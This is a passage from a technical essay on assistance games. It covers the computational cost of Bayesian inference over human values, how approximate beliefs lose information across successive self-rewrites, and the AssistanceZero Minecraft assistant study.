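All these hardness results concern the worst game of a given size, and many games have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies some of this structure for teams whose combined observations reveal the whole state. If no member's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the team also has a single goal state and every action costs the same, it drops to P-complete. Giving the team a goal without the other conditions doesn't lower the complexity.

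The difficulty of solving a CIRL game depends heavily on how many signals the human has. The coverage game is hard because she has fewer signals than the robot has actions, so the players must decide which robot actions no signal will request. If she had one button for every tray, she could order the one she wanted. Speech gives a person far more signals than buttons do, but she and the robot still have to agree on what her words mean, and she has to know which of the robot's actions would serve her best. The action-separable games of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are easy for a related reason. The human's first action reveals θ, which leaves an ordinary MDP.

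All of these shortcuts still depend on the size of Θ. The modified Bellman update calculates a value for every θ in every plan, and the running time of the 2026 algorithms is polynomial in the number of possible values of θ. That is fast for six recipes, but may be too slow if Θ has to describe everything a person might care about.

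## The computational cost of a posterior over complex values

A robot needs inference to form a belief and planning to act on it, and either can be intractable by itself. A robot that only watched a person would not need to plan, but it would still have to compute the probability of every θ after each of her actions. Inference was easy in the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved exactly, because there were at most six recipes.

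### How fast the value space grows

Suppose we describe a person's values with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether she eats meat and whether she minds interruptions. Each combination is a separate θ, so Θ has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 members. Storing a probability for each takes about 8.6 gigabytes. With 60 features, it takes about 9 billion gigabytes. If each of the 30 features instead has one of eleven strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, Θ has about 1.7 × 10³¹ members. The algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run in time polynomial in the size of Θ, so their running time can grow exponentially with the number of features.

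Time is a bigger problem than storage. To update its belief after one action, the robot needs the likelihood of that action under every θ. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, computing each likelihood means solving a planning problem to find the value of each of her actions. At a millisecond per θ, one update takes 12 days with 30 features and 35 years with 40.

The robot can reuse these results as long as its model of the world stays the same and the person acts as if she were alone. It can't reuse them if she is teaching, because the value of her action then depends on the robot's later response.

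Bayes' rule then divides by the normalising sum, Σ π(a | s, θ) b(θ), which is the action's overall probability, taken over all of Θ. The robot can compare two hypotheses without this sum, because it cancels out of their odds, but those odds alone don't give the probability of either hypothesis. If tea is twice as likely as coffee, its probability is two-thirds when those are the only possibilities, but only 2 per cent when other drinks share 97 per cent.

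Psychologists who study how people understand each other face the same problem. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that an observer infers a person's goals by Bayesian inverse planning, working backwards from her actions using a model of how she plans. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that computational models of goal inference have assumed a small, fixed set of goals. These models don't explain how people think of plausible goals when there are too many to list.

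### Why exact inference is hard

A robot can avoid listing every combination of features by using a Bayesian network. The network stores a small table for each feature, giving that feature's probabilities for each setting of the features that directly influence it. If each of the 30 features depends on at most three others, the tables need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers instead of a billion.

The robot saves storage this way, but not necessarily time. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a network can represent any logical formula, so a program that could compute every probability could also determine whether the formula can be true.

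The same difficulty can arise with a person's values. Suppose the robot proposes a holiday, and the person accepts only if her values satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the 30 features. One condition might be that she likes heat, likes museums or doesn't mind flying. If each feature has an independent prior of one half, the normalising sum for "yes" is the fraction of the 2³⁰ combinations that satisfy every condition. Even deciding whether this fraction is above zero is a standard NP-complete problem.

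Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, explains that deciding whether a probability exceeds a given threshold is complete for the class PP, which contains all of NP. A typical problem in PP asks whether more than half of all combinations make a formula true. Random sampling doesn't solve such problems efficiently because the margin may be tiny. With 30 features, detecting a majority of one combination would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas checking every combination would take about 10⁹ steps.

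Inference is much easier when the dependencies are local. Kwisthout measures how local they are by treewidth, which is low when the variables form small clusters with few connections between them. A program can then work through one cluster at a time. If the 30 features form a chain, and each depends only on the one before it, no table needs more than four entries.

Observing a person's actions can destroy this structure. Suppose liking hot drinks and liking caffeine are independent, each with probability one half, and a person makes coffee if she likes either. After seeing her make coffee, the robot gives "likes caffeine" a probability of two-thirds. If it then learns that she likes hot drinks, the probability falls back to one half, because that already explains the coffee. The two features are therefore no longer independent in the robot's posterior.

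An action that depends on all 30 features can make them all dependent on one another in the posterior, which then again requires a table with at least a billion entries unless the human model has other structure that a program can use. Inference is therefore hardest when the person being modeled considers everything she cares about before she acts.

### Approximate answers and best guesses

An approximate posterior would usually be enough for a robot, but in the worst case this is also hard to compute. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to find either an absolute approximation, which is within ε of the true probability, or a relative approximation, which is within a factor of 1 + ε. (For absolute approximations, ε has to be below one half, because an answer of 0.5 is never wrong by more than that.)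 No fast randomised algorithm can reliably find either kind unless RP = NP.

Relative accuracy matters for unlikely hypotheses with serious consequences. The robot choosing a cake should avoid nuts unless the probability of an allergy is below about 1 per cent. If the correct figure is 1.5 per cent, an estimate of 0.5 per cent is off by only 0.01 in absolute terms, but it leads the robot to serve the cake with nuts. A relative approximation with ε = 0.1 would be at least 1.36 per cent, so the robot would serve the plain cake.

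Huggins concludes that near-certainty makes the problem hard. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An optimal approximation algorithm for Bayesian inference*, gave an efficient randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities. The probability of each value of a variable depends on the variables that influence it, and the method requires the ratio between that probability's maximum and minimum to grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

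In the kitchen example, the person leaves the kettle alone with probability 0.1 if she prefers tea and 0.7 if she prefers coffee, so a coffee drinker is seven times as likely to leave it alone. In the Boltzmann-rational version, a coffee drinker is about 130 times as likely as a tea drinker to start the coffee machine when β is 5, and about 500 million times as likely when β is 20. A lower β assumes that people make more mistakes, which keeps this ratio smaller and so also makes the calculation easier.

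A long history can make inference hard again. Over 30 mornings, ratios of 7 can multiply to about 2 × 10²⁵. In a rich value space, a program that draws hypotheses from the prior will then almost never draw one that fits the evidence.

Small probabilities also take many samples to estimate. To get within 10 per cent of the correct value with 95 per cent confidence, a program needs about 400 samples for a probability of 0.5 and about 380,000 for a probability of 0.001. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the program may not be able to work out how many samples it needs. The number is finite only if the probability is above zero, and deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard.

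The robot could look only for the most probable θ, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis. But *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that this is hard too, even for various restricted kinds of network. Kwisthout adds that finding a hypothesis that is merely good enough is also NP-hard, under any reasonable definition of "good enough". He therefore considers it "fundamentally flawed" to defend Bayesian models of the mind by saying that people only approximate the right answer.

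People infer each other's goals quickly, though, so some condition must make the cases they deal with easier. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2010) and *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) examine what such conditions might be. According to Kwisthout's summary of the complexity analysis of Baker and colleagues' model, it is generally hard to infer the most probable combination of a person's goals from her actions if she has many goals at once. The inference is tractable if that combination has a high probability.

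When the most probable combination of features has a high probability, a program can find it with fewer checks. If the program can calculate the probabilities of partial combinations, it can set one feature at a time and discard any partial combination that is less probable than the most probable complete one. If that complete combination has a probability of at least one half, at most two partial combinations remain after each step, so 30 features take about a hundred checks. If its probability is one in a million, up to a million can remain. Inference is therefore easiest when the robot is nearly certain, which is also when a posterior is least useful to it.

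### What each approximation loses

These results concern the worst case, and an approximation may work well for the people a robot actually meets. But every approximation discards some of the posterior, and a successor cannot inherit what its predecessor never stored. For 30 yes-or-no features, the main options are:

| Form of belief | What the robot stores | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | About a billion probabilities | Nothing |
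| 1,000 samples | 1,000 combinations | Most very unlikely hypotheses |
| Factored belief | 30 probabilities | Connections between features |
| Ensemble of five models | 5 combinations | Most unlikely hypotheses, and errors the models share |
| Point estimate | 1 combination | All uncertainty |

Sampling avoids the normalising sum. In a common method, the program starts with any θ and repeatedly proposes changing one feature. It always accepts the new θ if it is more probable, and accepts it one time in three if it is a third as probable. In the long run, the program visits each θ in proportion to its posterior probability. It still has to solve a planning problem for each new θ it considers, but perhaps thousands of them instead of a billion.

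The robot can then choose an action by averaging rewards over the samples, without calculating any probabilities. But the average can miss unlikely hypotheses. If a guest has a 5 per cent chance of a nut allergy, there is an 8 per cent chance that none of 50 independent samples will include the allergy, in which case the robot will serve the nut cake.

A factored belief stores a separate probability for each feature. Suppose a guest wants either fish with white wine or beef with red, each with probability 0.5, and no other combination has value to her. A factored belief records only that each food and each wine has a probability of 0.5. The robot then values fish with red wine as highly as fish with white, although she certainly doesn't want fish with red. If she asks for fish, a robot with the full posterior can infer that it should pour white wine, but a robot with the factored belief learns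 nothing about which wine she wants.

Designers can also simplify the reward function by making it a weighted sum of features. If the robot will get no more evidence, it then needs only the posterior average of each weight to choose its action. However, a weighted sum can't represent someone who likes milk or lemon in her tea but hates the two together, unless the designers add a feature for the combination.

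A variational method looks for the distribution in some simple family, such as bell curves, that is closest to the posterior. Suppose the robot's posterior over the room temperature a person wants has equal narrow peaks at 18 and 24 degrees. One common measure of closeness gives a bell curve centred on 21, even though the posterior gives that temperature very little probability. Another gives a curve that fits one peak and misses the other.

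An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models whose disagreement designers treat as a sign of uncertainty. Even if five models were independent draws from the posterior, there would be about a 77 per cent chance that none of them matched a hypothesis with 5 per cent probability. Models trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, and designers could then take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

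A point estimate takes the least memory but loses the most information. If the robot is 90 per cent sure of each of 30 independent features, its best guess has only a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of being right about all of them. A robot that stored only that guess would have no record of its uncertainty, and so no reason to ask about any feature.

### Errors over successive rewrites

The hardness results do not deal with self-modification, but we can use Bayes' rule to work out what happens when successors inherit an approximate posterior. Suppose a robot gives tea a probability of 60 per cent, coffee 30 per cent and twenty other drinks 0.5 per cent each. To save time, its successor drops every hypothesis below 1 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance that this removes the right drink. If it does, five observations that each favour that drink over all the others by 3 to 1 would have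 raised its probability from 0.5 per cent to 55 per cent in the original robot, but it stays at zero in the successor.

Dropping every hypothesis whose posterior falls below 1 per cent is fairly safe in a small value space. If the human model is correct and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.4, then by Ville's inequality the chance of ever dropping it is at most 0.01/0.4, or 2.5 per cent. With N hypotheses, the overall chance of ever dropping the true one is at most N per cent, however often successors apply the rule. For tea and coffee that is 2 per cent, but for a hundred hypotheses the bound is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. With 30 features and a uniform prior, every hypothesis starts below 1 per cent, so the rule would delete them all.

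Small errors can also add up. Let the error δ between two beliefs be the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of hypotheses. If each rewrite changes the belief by at most 0.01, then 30 rewrites without new evidence change it by at most 0.3. Random errors partly cancel and might come to about 0.05, but systematic errors accumulate. If every successor raises the odds on tea by 10 per cent, a two-thirds probability of tea becomes 97 per cent after 30 rewrites. Later evidence can correct this if the successor still updates properly. Two mornings without the kettle, each favouring coffee by 7 to 1, would more than cancel the increase.

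A robot that stores its posterior as samples can lose hypotheses even if its successors have no bias. Suppose only one of its 100 samples includes a nut allergy, and each successor draws 100 new samples at random, with replacement, from the old ones. The allergy hypothesis disappears in the first rewrite 37 per cent of the time and within 30 rewrites about 94 per cent of the time, although nobody has produced any evidence against it. Designers can prevent this by having each successor copy the samples unchanged.

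An error in the belief can grow suddenly when something unlikely happens. If the successor has the correct human model and sees evidence e, then

error after the update ≤ δ / P(e),

where P(e) is the probability that the original robot gave to the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by a likelihood, which is at most 1 and so cannot make the error larger. It then divides by P(e), which can make it much larger.

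Suppose the original robot thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that caffeine makes a person ill. One successor halves this figure and another drops the hypothesis. The person then refuses a cup of coffee, as she certainly would if caffeine made her ill. The three beliefs after the refusal depend on how likely she was to refuse for some other reason:

| Chance of refusing if caffeine is harmless | P(e) | Original robot | Halved | Dropped |
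|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.118 | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.030 | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.021 | 95% | 91% | 0% |

The error of the successor that dropped the hypothesis reaches the bound in every row. In the third row, it has grown from 2 percentage points to 67. The other successor's error rises from 1 point to 17, then falls to 4 because very strong evidence outweighs the mistake in its starting belief.

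The error, averaged over everything the person might do, can at most double after one observation. A tester who compares the two robots on ordinary days may therefore see almost no difference between them. Large errors appear after rare events, and the person's objection is often a rare event. A robot that is confident in its plan expects her to accept it, so an error in its inherited belief may matter most when she tries to stop the robot.

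### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The largest assistance game described so far has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than a robot could list, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. In this game, from *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helps people build houses in the computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

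The assistant uses a factored belief, with a separate probability for each block type at each position, so it stores 11,000 probabilities instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. This works well because the reward is a sum over single blocks. If the assistant believes a block is right with probability p, placing it has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, however the block relates to the rest of the house. On immediate reward alone, the assistant should place the block only if p is above one half.

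The assistant estimates these probabilities with a neural network instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. Researchers train the network on simulated games, in which they know the correct house, to predict the house from everything that has happened so far. The training houses act as the prior and the simulated builder as the human model. After each action, the network makes a new prediction for every position, so it can learn that a change to one part of a wall affects the rest, even though the stored probabilities do not record this connection.

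A successor that copied only the 11,000 probabilities could not revise them without the history and the trained network, or something equivalent. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant's contribution fell from about 25 per cent of the house to roughly zero. In a separate test, they removed a training penalty that prevented overfitting to the most recent houses by stopping the network from drifting too far from its earlier predictions. The contribution then fell to 18 per cent.

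To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search like that of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. The search simulates possible continuations, using the network to predict the person's actions and the reward. The researchers also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns to predict and act at the same time. Early in training most of its placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. These are the results with a simulated builder on 1,000 new houses:

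| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO came from training and not from extra computation during play.

The researchers compared eight human models, using recordings of 18 games played by five people. Two models assumed that people build nearly as well as they can. Both predicted real actions poorly, finished houses much faster than people did, and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning. After ten minutes, it had completed 75 per cent of a house on average, compared with 80 per cent for people.

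Sixteen people then tried the assistant. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the new assistant an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections: when someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the remaining wrong blocks itself.

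This is strong evidence that a robot can act usefully on an approximate posterior over an enormous value space. But that space is much simpler than human values. Every hypothesis is a house, every block counts equally, and the participants could see the finished plan. A factored belief would be less suitable if the value of one feature depended on many others. The study also used a fixed model of the human and did not test whether the belief would survive self-modification.

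### Uncertainty in language models

Developers usually train language-model assistants differently, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's responses, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements and train the model to score highly on it. Standard RLHF therefore produces a point estimate of the reward function rather than a posterior. *AssistanceZero* argues that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to remain uncertain about a user's goals, because training it to give single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking questions or hedging.

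A language model may still represent several interpretations of a request internally, and it can ask which one the user meant. But standard RLHF doesn't require the model to assign those interpretations probabilities that follow Bayes' rule. It also doesn't produce an explicit list of hypotheses about human values that developers could inspect, copy into the next model and check.

The paper on the Minecraft assistant outlines how developers could train a language model through an assistance game instead. The user's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. For a coding assistant, θ could be a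 set of tests, some hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs she hadn't noticed.

They present this as future work. The hypotheses would describe tasks, such as fixing a program, rather than everything a person cares about, and the reward would be only as reliable as the model that judged it. If the assistant learned to infer the task the way the Minecraft assistant did, much of its prior and update rule would be in the network's weights. Retraining could then change both at once. To detect the change, developers would have to compare the old and new models on the same conversations, including some where the user says something unexpected.
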